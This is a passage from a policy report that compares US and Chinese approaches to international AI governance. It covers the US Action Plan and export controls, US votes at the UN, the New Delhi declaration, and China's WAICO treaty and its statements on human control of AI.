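| Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment | American exporters, and foreign companies that the controls reach | Nothing |
| Alignment of allies' controls | Allies, under threat of tariffs and export rules | Nothing specified |
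| Security testing of frontier models | No company; developers take part as partners | Nothing |
| Screening of DNA orders | American research institutions with federal funding | Nothing, though the plan seeks adoption abroad |

American companies have legal duties under this programme. For example, an exporter that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks American law. But the US government wrote that rule and can relax it without consulting anyone. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and in July, days before the plan appeared, it told the company it would grant licences.

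The White House accepts that the most powerful AI systems may pose new risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It expects the risks in American models to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". It wants CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that replaced the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate these systems with their developers. The Action Plan's international section sets no threshold at which a company would have to stop training or withhold a model.

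The exception is in biology, where the AI Action Plan proposes a binding domestic rule. Any institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The United States would then work with allies to spread the practice abroad. The rule would apply to laboratories and would not require any AI company to change how it builds models.

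### The dispute over the plan

*Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign policy think tank, criticises the AI Action Plan for trying to make other countries dependent on American technology and for describing partners mostly as "potential customers or as obstacles to be brought into compliance". It welcomes the plan's intention to counter China in international bodies. Just Security, a national security law forum, contrasts the plan with the one China issued the same week, which promotes shared standards and does not mention the United States. This comparison is slightly generous to China, because a plan can be courteous without binding the country that issued it.

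The critics are right that the burdens are mostly one-sided. The administration's best defence is that export controls fail if other suppliers fill the gap. American companies already forgo sales to China, and the plan's stated aim is to "level the playing field between U.S. and allied controls". The United States and an ally such as the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, both give up sales, which is a kind of reciprocity. It differs considerably from the reciprocal duty in AI treaty proposals, because both countries restrict trade with a third country and neither gives up building more capable AI.

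The threat of tariffs weakens this defence. An ally that adopts American controls to avoid a penalty has not necessarily agreed that they are fair, and it gets no say over later ones. The White House proposes working with allies on new controls, but it also wants the power to punish allies that disagree.

### Declining a declaration and refusing a duty

The United States declined to sign a non-binding text in Paris. The refusal is evidence of the administration's attitude, just as the signatures at Bletchley and Seoul were evidence of the previous administration's attitude.

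The Biden administration endorsed the earlier summit declarations on frontier AI but opposed letting a treaty regulate the companies that build it. In the negotiations on the Council of Europe convention, it threatened to stay out if binding duties extended to private companies in general.

The United States' refusal to endorse even the loose Paris declaration is weaker evidence than it seems that it would reject a treaty. The Trump administration's known objections were to regulation that slows the industry, to foreign rules on American companies and to the cultural content of international texts. A narrow agreement with China on a specific danger could avoid the last two objections but would still have to overcome the first. Neither the Paris declaration nor the Action Plan tested whether the administration would accept such an agreement. The administration explicitly rejected global AI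 governance later, at the United Nations and in New Delhi.

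## United States votes and statements at the United Nations and New Delhi

In Paris, American officials objected to excessive regulation and, reportedly, to the wording of one declaration. By September 2025 they objected to any global governance of AI. Over the next five months the United States voted against four UN texts on the subject, none of them legally binding. In the same period it endorsed one broad international text, the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Trump repeated the objection to global governance before the General Assembly in September 2026.

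### Kratsios at the Security Council

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, announced the new US position in a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. He said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," and also rejected global governance of AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

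He argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He said good results would come from free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states. But for national security work, he promised to meet the standards "found in the laws of the United States", which Congress can change without other countries' agreement.

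Kratsios also listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" among the "ideological fixations" that hold back progress. The case for limiting AI capabilities by treaty rests largely on the danger that very powerful systems could cause a catastrophe. A government that dismisses this danger has little reason to accept such limits, whether they come from the UN or from a treaty it helped to write.

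Trump had been warmer towards the UN a day earlier. He promised the General Assembly that the White House would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The convention binds the United States but has no inspectors. Trump was therefore offering AI as a way to check compliance with an existing duty, which is compatible with refusing new duties on AI itself.

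The speech went further than the administration had gone in Paris. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that US officials did not explicitly reject global governance when they declined to sign the Paris declaration. Trump's first administration had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. China disagreed with the United States in the Council and supported a central role for the UN.

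### The Global Dialogue and the panel

Kratsios spoke on the eve of the UN's launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments and others discuss safety, the needs of poorer countries and how national rules fit together. A second new body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews existing research and reports on it each year. Both deal only with civilian AI.

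An advisory group to the secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed the two bodies in September 2024. Governments agreed to create them that month, and the General Assembly adopted the details by consensus on 26 August 2025, meaning that no state asked for a vote. The United States could have asked for one but let the AI resolution through, four weeks before Kratsios's speech. It was willing to vote alone at that meeting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics.

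The United States stayed away from the launch on 25 September, according to CSIS, although Microsoft and Meta took part. Meta encouraged other countries to follow the American AI Action Plan.

### The votes of autumn 2025

The General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and sends its drafts to the full Assembly for a final vote. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the committee on 27 October, called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and presented this view as settled presidential policy. It also predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements.

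The full Assembly voted on three AI texts on 1 December and on the members of the scientific panel in February 2026. The United States was opposed in all four votes.

| Text | What it would have required | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, December 2025 | Informal talks between states in Geneva | 167–5–5 | Against | In favour (inferred) |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | More work on the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to later negotiations | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
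| AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of those systems | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained in committee |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | No action by states; appointed 40 experts | 117–2–2 | Against | In favour |

The December tallies come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. For the military AI vote, it lists only the states that opposed the text or abstained. China is not listed, so it almost certainly voted in favour. For the nuclear command vote, it does not list the 44 abstainers, but the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that China abstained in committee on 31 October. Five states voted against all three December texts: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

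The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a resolution urging states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI through national, regional and global efforts. It also set up three days of talks in 2026, which UN staff would summarize. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States delegation said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a regime of centralised control over the technology and over American "warfighters", and called any attempt to settle AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The delegation objected to where the talks might lead, and did not say that the resolution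 itself would establish such control. It welcomed discussion of military AI outside the UN.

In the same document, the delegation joined the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution and recognised the "significance" of the Global Mechanism, a new permanent UN forum on that subject. It disliked the references to gender and development goals in the report behind the forum and did not want extra costs. But it accepted a permanent UN process on cybersecurity while rejecting three days of informal talks on AI. General dislike of the UN therefore does not fully explain the objection, which is specific to AI.

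**Autonomous weapons.** Austria and 30 other states proposed this text on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The text stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. The Assembly called on the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish drafting the elements of an agreement. Of the three December texts, this one came closest to starting a treaty. The United States had voted for the previous year's version.

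The Assembly used its strongest language on AI in nuclear command. It "demanded" that nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, keep human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. But a General Assembly resolution cannot make that demand binding, and the text provided for no inspections.

The United States probably opposed this text at least as much because of nuclear weapons as because of AI governance. Britain and France also voted against it, though they do not share Kratsios's doctrine. All three governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers often resist resolutions in which other states tell them how to run their arsenals, even when they accept the principle. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, therefore read too much into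 the votes when it wrote in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that opposition and abstentions by nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signalled "grave danger".

### The vote on the scientific panel

In February 2026 the secretary-general put forward 40 people for the new panel. They came from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, as Minkara writes for the UN's information centre in Washington. The Assembly normally approves such lists without a vote, but the United States asked for one.

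The United States representative registered a "strong objection" to the UN's artificial intelligence panel "as currently constituted" and called both the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

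Only Paraguay voted with the United States. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia. Israel, which had opposed all three December texts, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. Ukraine abstained, citing concern about an expert Russia had nominated. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue".

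Of the four texts, this one least fits the description of an attempt at control. The panel summarises published research and cannot set rules, inspect a data centre or require a company to show it a model. Governments could still use its findings to argue for regulation, as they have with the reports of the UN's climate panel. That is a reason to care who sits on it, and the words "as currently constituted" may reflect this concern, but in its speech the United States mostly objected to the panel existing at all.

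### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth AI summit that month. On 20 February Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed its change of focus from AI safety to AI's impact, but complained that the UN's Global Dialogue and other forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

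AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) carried these remarks while delegates were still waiting for the leaders' statement, and recalled Vance's warning in Paris. The United States did endorse the summit's declaration, although reports of this kind had made a second refusal look likely. The list of endorsers that the Indian embassy in Belgrade published with the text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration includes the United States at number 86 and China at number 15. MeriTalk, an American trade publication, also reported that the United States had signed. The Indian government counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 after three late additions, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

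The wording shows why the administration could accept the text. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "governance", "safety" and "risk" never appear. Endorsers "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful projects and a network of scientific institutions. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also promise to respect national sovereignty, the principle Kratsios had defended in New York.

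CSIS had taken Kratsios's Security Council speech as a sign that the United States was sceptical of voluntary compacts as well as UN rules. Five months later, the United States endorsed the declaration, a voluntary compact, alongside China, Russia and Iran. It will apparently sign an international text on AI if the text contains no restrictions and gives no institution a continuing role in setting them. The declaration would not oblige the United States, China or any company to change how it develops AI.

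At the summit, the American delegation argued that full self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country, but that "strategic autonomy" was possible with American help. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing chip supplies. There is some tension in this idea of sovereignty, because a country that builds its AI on American chips avoids UN supervision but is still subject to American export controls.

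### "Real-world harms" and Trump's 2026 speech

In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But officials were discussing the "potential benefits" of working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He described this as identifying "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination".

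The distinction leaves room for practical cooperation. Cyberattacks are among the more serious dangers of frontier models, but sharing information about attacks is much less demanding than limiting the systems that make them possible. Helberg did not mention limits on training or any obligation on the United States, and he said the administration had not yet decided what to do. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* also notes another voluntary arrangement, an executive order from the same week under which companies may let the federal government review models before release.

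Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). His reason was competition with China, which he said America led "by a lot" and would continue to lead. He said he would not "stifle growth" of something he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, though he promised to be "very careful".

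The Security Council met on AI the next day. The heads of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the Council for global cooperation on safety, but American policy still followed Trump's statement.

In New York, the United States rejected global regulation, but it did not rule out dealing with China directly. The administration was pursuing talks with Beijing on AI the same month.

### Autonomous weapons and the November proposals

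Most of the American refusals were of non-binding texts, so the talks on autonomous weapons are better evidence of how the United States responds to a possible binding duty. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* reports that Guterres asked in the September 2025 debate for a legally binding instrument by 2026 to ban lethal weapons that operate without human control. In November 2026 he repeated the appeal to a conference of more than 120 states in Geneva, asking for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

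The conference agreed only to hold more talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the effort as having "run aground". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement and left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. The Biden administration had also preferred a non-binding approach to these weapons, so the US refusal predates Kratsios's doctrine. The Assembly's annual resolution still had wide support, with 163 states in favour that autumn, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

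On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A framework could be binding or voluntary, but the call for oversight goes further than the panel or the Global Dialogue, neither of which supervises anyone.

Two days later, a vote in the Assembly's economic committee showed how hard it would be to agree on such a framework. The draft only affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The EU had welcomed the scientific panel nine months earlier. Its objection means that the United States is not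 always alone in objecting to UN texts about AI, although the EU has no general policy against international rules and has ratified the Council of Europe convention.

### The sovereignty argument

The United States argues first that voters cannot remove a UN body that regulates AI badly, as they can a government. A global institution would also give rival governments a say over technology that the United States considers essential to its economy and defence. And a mistake in a global rule would do more damage than a mistake in one country's law, because no country would be free to try a different approach. These are reasonable concerns about a world regulator with real powers.

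None of the texts the United States voted against would have created a binding international duty. They provided for meetings, a panel of experts and recommendations. When NBC News asked Amandeep Gill, the secretary-general's envoy on technology, about Kratsios's speech, he said that regulation stays with sovereign jurisdictions. Even a treaty that came out of these discussions would bind only the states that chose to join it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also works by consensus, so the United States can block a text there before it becomes a treaty.

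American officials could answer that they were objecting to where these processes were heading, and this has some merit. According to CSIS, the advisory group that proposed the Global Dialogue wanted it to work towards a multilateral governance framework, and the Assembly's text on autonomous weapons openly pointed towards negotiations. There is also a legal reason for voting no, which the delegation did not mention in its explanation. Repeated resolutions can help to show that a rule has become customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. A state that objects clearly and consistently while such a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. This could justify voting against the demand on nuclear command, but hardly against appointing scientists.

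Guterres's November proposal is harder to defend by saying that the UN seeks no central authority, because the United States would give up some control if independent overseers could examine American companies. But it would do so by consent, as it did when it accepted IAEA inspections at selected nuclear facilities. States regularly use their sovereignty to accept obligations in return for other states accepting the same ones.

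A treaty that the United States negotiated with China, ratified with the Senate's consent and could leave by giving notice would therefore meet most of the sovereignty objection, but not the objection Trump made in September 2026. He wanted to keep an American lead and avoid slowing growth, and a binding limit on frontier AI would threaten both even if the United States had drafted the whole treaty.

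## China's capacity-building offers and its World AI Cooperation Organization

China has supported the UN processes that the United States rejects, and its own AI diplomacy since 2023 has centred on capacity-building. In five texts between October 2023 and July 2026, it offered other countries training, joint research, open models and help with computing, or asked the world to provide them. Four of the texts are statements, plans or recommendations. The fifth, the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a treaty, which China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026. The treaty commits members to pay contributions and work through common procedures, but it does not limit the AI that China or anyone else may build.

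### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short list of principles, mostly worded as what countries "should" do. China (2025) submitted the same text to a UN commission two years later, so it is still current policy. It says countries should help developing countries close the gap in AI, but gives no amounts. It is firmer in opposing "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The United States had tightened its export rules on AI chips the day before Xi spoke.

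In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the Biden administration supported it. China had co-sponsored the American resolution on AI a few months earlier. The Assembly "encourages" and "calls upon" states to share knowledge, train people and do research together. It also asks for a business environment that is "non-discriminatory", a word China can quote against export controls. The resolution is a non-binding recommendation and covers only civilian AI.

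Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented China's own plan, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, in New York that September. In it, China said it was willing to work with developing countries on computing infrastructure, supply chains, open-source software, data in more languages and risk assessment. Its clearest numerical promise was to hold ten training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

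Some of this training has taken place. A first workshop, in Shanghai in September 2024, drew participants from nearly 40 countries, and another followed in Beijing in May 2025. China and Zambia also set up a group of friendly states at the UN to promote AI capacity-building. At the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, institutions from a Global AI Capacity Development Network held a round table, according to Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026). These events are modest evidence of delivery, but they give little indication of whether a ministry in Lusaka or Vientiane can now run a model it could not run before, which depends on chips, electricity and paid staff.

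China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. The 13-point plan is addressed to all countries. It proposes faster construction of data centres and clean power, common standards for computing, cross-border open-source communities, and joint laboratories and training for poorer countries. It does not specify how many chips or how much money China would contribute.

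| Text | Legal form | Typical verbs | Quantity promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Chinese government statement | "should", "oppose" | None |
| General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | UN recommendation | "encourages", "calls upon" | None |
| Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | Chinese government plan | "willing to" | Ten training programmes by the end of 2025 |
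| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Proposal to all countries | "should", "promote", "support" | None |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Treaty | "shall" | Annual contributions, on a scale still to be set |

### How WAICO came about

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in a speech to the 2025 World AI Conference, on the day China published that year's action plan. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* summarised the offer at that stage as training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. In June 2026 the government published a white paper on global governance and, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for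 World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), stepped up its preparations for the organisation.

Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists ministers or senior officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The next day, Xi declared the organisation established and called it China's answer to "the call of the Global South". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres attended and described the organisation as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

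Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives a full list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list has 16 Asian signatories (counting Russia), 13 African, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three European (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). No EU member had signed, nor had India, Japan, Britain or the United States. By November the total was 38.

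The signatories launched WAICO politically in July, but its treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force. China was the first to ratify, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the agreement less than four months after Wang signed it. The one-sentence decision, printed in full in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), contains no reservation. Three days after the approval, a foreign ministry spokesman was still talking about preparing the organisation and getting it running, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

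### The founding agreement

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. It is to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, widen cooperation in a "non-discriminatory environment", narrow the gap in access between countries, and address AI's risks together. Article 3 confines the work to civilian AI and lists the functions:

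- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them;
- cooperating on capacity-building;
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- cooperating on research and open-source software;
- supporting the UN's work on AI governance and cooperating with other international organisations.

The World AI Cooperation Organization has two organs: a Council of all members, which makes decisions and elects its own chair, and a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions. Its seat is in Shanghai. Any state can apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and the Council can admit non-member states and organisations as observers.

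The organisation's members normally decide by consensus, and two-thirds of them must be present. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With all 38 signatories as members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would pass a proposal if all 26 voted. Magliveras mentions no veto for China. China could therefore lose a vote in the organisation it founded, although the chance is small while it is the host, the leading AI power among the members and probably a large contributor.

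Magliveras worries more about the early period. With only three members, two would make a quorum, and he warns that a single favourable vote could then pass a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, but he is right that an organisation of three would be close to a bilateral arrangement.

Each WAICO member's annual contribution is based on its class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects. It can accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. With the Council's approval, a Chinese AI company could therefore help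 fund the body that matches developing countries with suppliers.

### What members must do

Once in force, the WAICO agreement will bind every state that ratifies it. Members must pay their contributions, and a state leaving the organisation must give at least a year's notice and settle its debts. As the host state, China will probably have somewhat more duties to the organisation than other members, since hosts normally grant legal immunities to an international body's staff and premises. Until the agreement enters into force, China and the other signatories have only the interim duty not to defeat its purpose.

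These duties concern the running of the organisation. The provisions that Magliveras describes do not require any member to test a model, report a training run, admit an inspector or withhold a dangerous system. One stated purpose is to address risks "collectively", but the provisions set out no procedure for doing so. After the signing, the Chinese state television report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (CCTV News, 2026) called WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said that joining would bring no "unnecessary constraints or restrictions" on any country's AI development.

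The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that members consider necessary, and Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. But he does not identify an article that gives the Council power to impose them on members, and an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it. Even if WAICO could bind its members, a safety cap on the most capable models would restrain Chinese companies and hardly anyone else, because China is the only frontier state among the signatories. The United States, which would have to accept a matching limit, is not a signatory.

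### The charge of technology denial

China criticises the United States in all of these offers. The most advanced AI depends on chips designed by American companies. A few American allies manufacture these chips or supply the machines that make them. Washington can therefore use export controls to slow AI development in countries that have broken no international rule. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises the official Chinese view that controls on chips and model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) are attempts to preserve "technological hegemony" by splitting up supply chains. It also reports that a Chinese research institute contrasts WAICO with an American model of export controls and closed groups.

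The complaint also applies to safety rules when a leading country cites safety or security as its reason for withholding technology from others. A rule that freezes capabilities, or licenses only approved developers, would tend to favour whoever was ahead when it took effect. The NPT favoured the five nuclear-weapon states in this way, and a developing country could reasonably ask whether an AI treaty would do the same for the countries leading in AI.

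Pakistan, one of the 29 original signatories of WAICO, made its own version of the complaint at the Security Council in September 2026. Unlike China, Pakistan trains no frontier models and is mainly a customer. The United States justifies its chip controls by its rivalry with China, but its October 2023 rules extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to several dozen other countries, including Pakistan. Pakistan also has long experience of technology controls, because it has nuclear weapons outside the NPT and the main group of nuclear suppliers restricts trade with it.

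The United States answers that chips sold to a third country can end up in China, and that a close partner of China is a plausible route. This risk justifies checks on where chips go, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to sell them to a hospital or university that will accept such checks. The Trump administration has also given critics an argument by saying it aims to win a race as well as prevent harm.

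China's own conduct weakens its charge. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and magnets. The controls provided for case-by-case review of sales for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. China suspended them the following month after talks with Washington. It saw the controls as a response to American pressure, but it was doing what it condemns, using its hold on a supply chain to decide what others may build. China also has its own frontier companies, which puts it in a very different position from the poor countries on whose behalf it often makes the argument.

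### Equal access or a bid for markets

There are good reasons to take the offer of equal access at face value. Many countries lack computing power, skilled people and data in their own languages, and the nearly unanimous support for the 2024 resolution suggests that China identified a real demand. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of strong models, which anyone can download and keep using even if relations with Beijing worsen. WAICO's decision rule gives small members a say. CCTV News reported that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties, so a member could keep buying from American companies.

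The commercial and political motives are just as visible. WAICO's supply-and-demand platform would match buyers with sellers, and China has the most to sell of any member. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road and asks whether the result will be "genuine pluralism" or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. A country that builds its public services on one supplier's technical standards finds it expensive to change later. The signing also took place around a trade event, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported the two together. Commentators in state media have been open about the political ambition. Xu (2025), writing for the broadcaster CGTN, called the proposal a pivotal step in rethinking how the world organises cooperation.

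The two readings are compatible. Countries often sell what their customers need, and the American programme for exporting a full set of AI technology combines the same motives, with stricter security conditions for the buyer. China would show more about its priorities if it helped members in ways that brought it no sales, such as paying for computing on whichever chips a member preferred. China's offer is weakest on chips. Li acknowledged in his 2025 speech that AI chips were in short supply, and Chinese companies want the scarce ones for themselves.

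China has so far made no commitment to keep providing access, which matters more for a treaty limiting AI than its motive for offering that access. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 texts can lapse without any breach of law, and WAICO's members promise to cooperate but not to provide particular goods. Chinese companies publish their model weights by choice and could stop with the next release.

### Restraint by China

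The provisions in these texts that come closest to restraint concern how states treat each other. The 2023 initiative says that countries should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when supplying AI products there, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other states' affairs. These principles would limit what China does abroad if it observed them, but they are political statements with no means of checking compliance. They do not limit the capability of the systems that Chinese companies train, and neither does the general language on safety and human control in the initiative and the later plans.

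China's capacity-building programme resembles the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation, but it lacks the treaty's other commitments. China does not ask Zambia or Indonesia to forgo any kind of AI in return for training, and it does not offer to hold back its own most capable systems.

The programme may even be in some tension with a capability limit. If governments agreed that models above a certain level were too dangerous to spread, they would have to stop companies from publishing the weights and probably track large stocks of chips. China has spent three years telling developing countries that such restrictions are unfair to them. It could still support a limit if poorer countries kept access to less dangerous systems and the leading states accepted the strictest duties, but none of its offers from 2023 to 2026 proposes such an arrangement.

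## What China has said about limits on its own AI

Chinese leaders regularly call for global rules on AI and say people must stay in control of it. But in their main speeches from 2023 to 2026, they did not accept any ceiling on the systems that Chinese companies may train. Their most specific position on a binding limit concerns autonomous weapons, which China defines so narrowly that a ban would affect few weapons that armies want. China has gone further at home, where companies must register a chatbot with the government before releasing it to the public.

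### Human control in official speeches

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun said the world should "prevent this technology from becoming a runaway horse" (ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). He also wanted people to be able to stop an AI system at critical moments. But he asked the UN only to coordinate guiding principles, which would not bind anyone.

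In the September 2025 debate at which Kratsios rejected global governance, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said it was "essential to ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. He asked all countries, "major countries in particular", to be prudent with military AI and to prevent an arms race. That includes China, but the duty is vague because Ma did not say what prudence would rule out.

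China's most authoritative statement is Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the Shanghai conference where he launched WAICO. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English version).

The Chinese text of Xi's speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026), is as firm as the English translation on human control but less specific about who must act. Many of its sentences have no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese official prose, and the translators supplied "we". They also wrote "put in place" for laws and monitoring systems, but the Chinese verb means to promote building them. Near the end, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control need improving.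 He did not name any measure that China would adopt.

Xi gave no threshold or deadline for controlling dangerous AI. His numerical pledges were all for aid. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, build application centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

Other officials have taken similar positions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang said countries needed wider agreement on how to balance development and safety, but his main proposal was the new organisation, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). In September 2026 Fu Cong, Zhang's successor at the UN, asked the Security Council for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also said that humans must always have the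 final power to decide. He said this at the end of a sentence about military AI, so it is not a general promise about civilian models.

Chinese officials usually combine these appeals with complaints about being denied technology. In December 2024 Fu opposed "discriminatory barriers" (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*). In November 2026 he warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xi made the same objection right after his sentence on human control.

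### A ban on autonomous weapons

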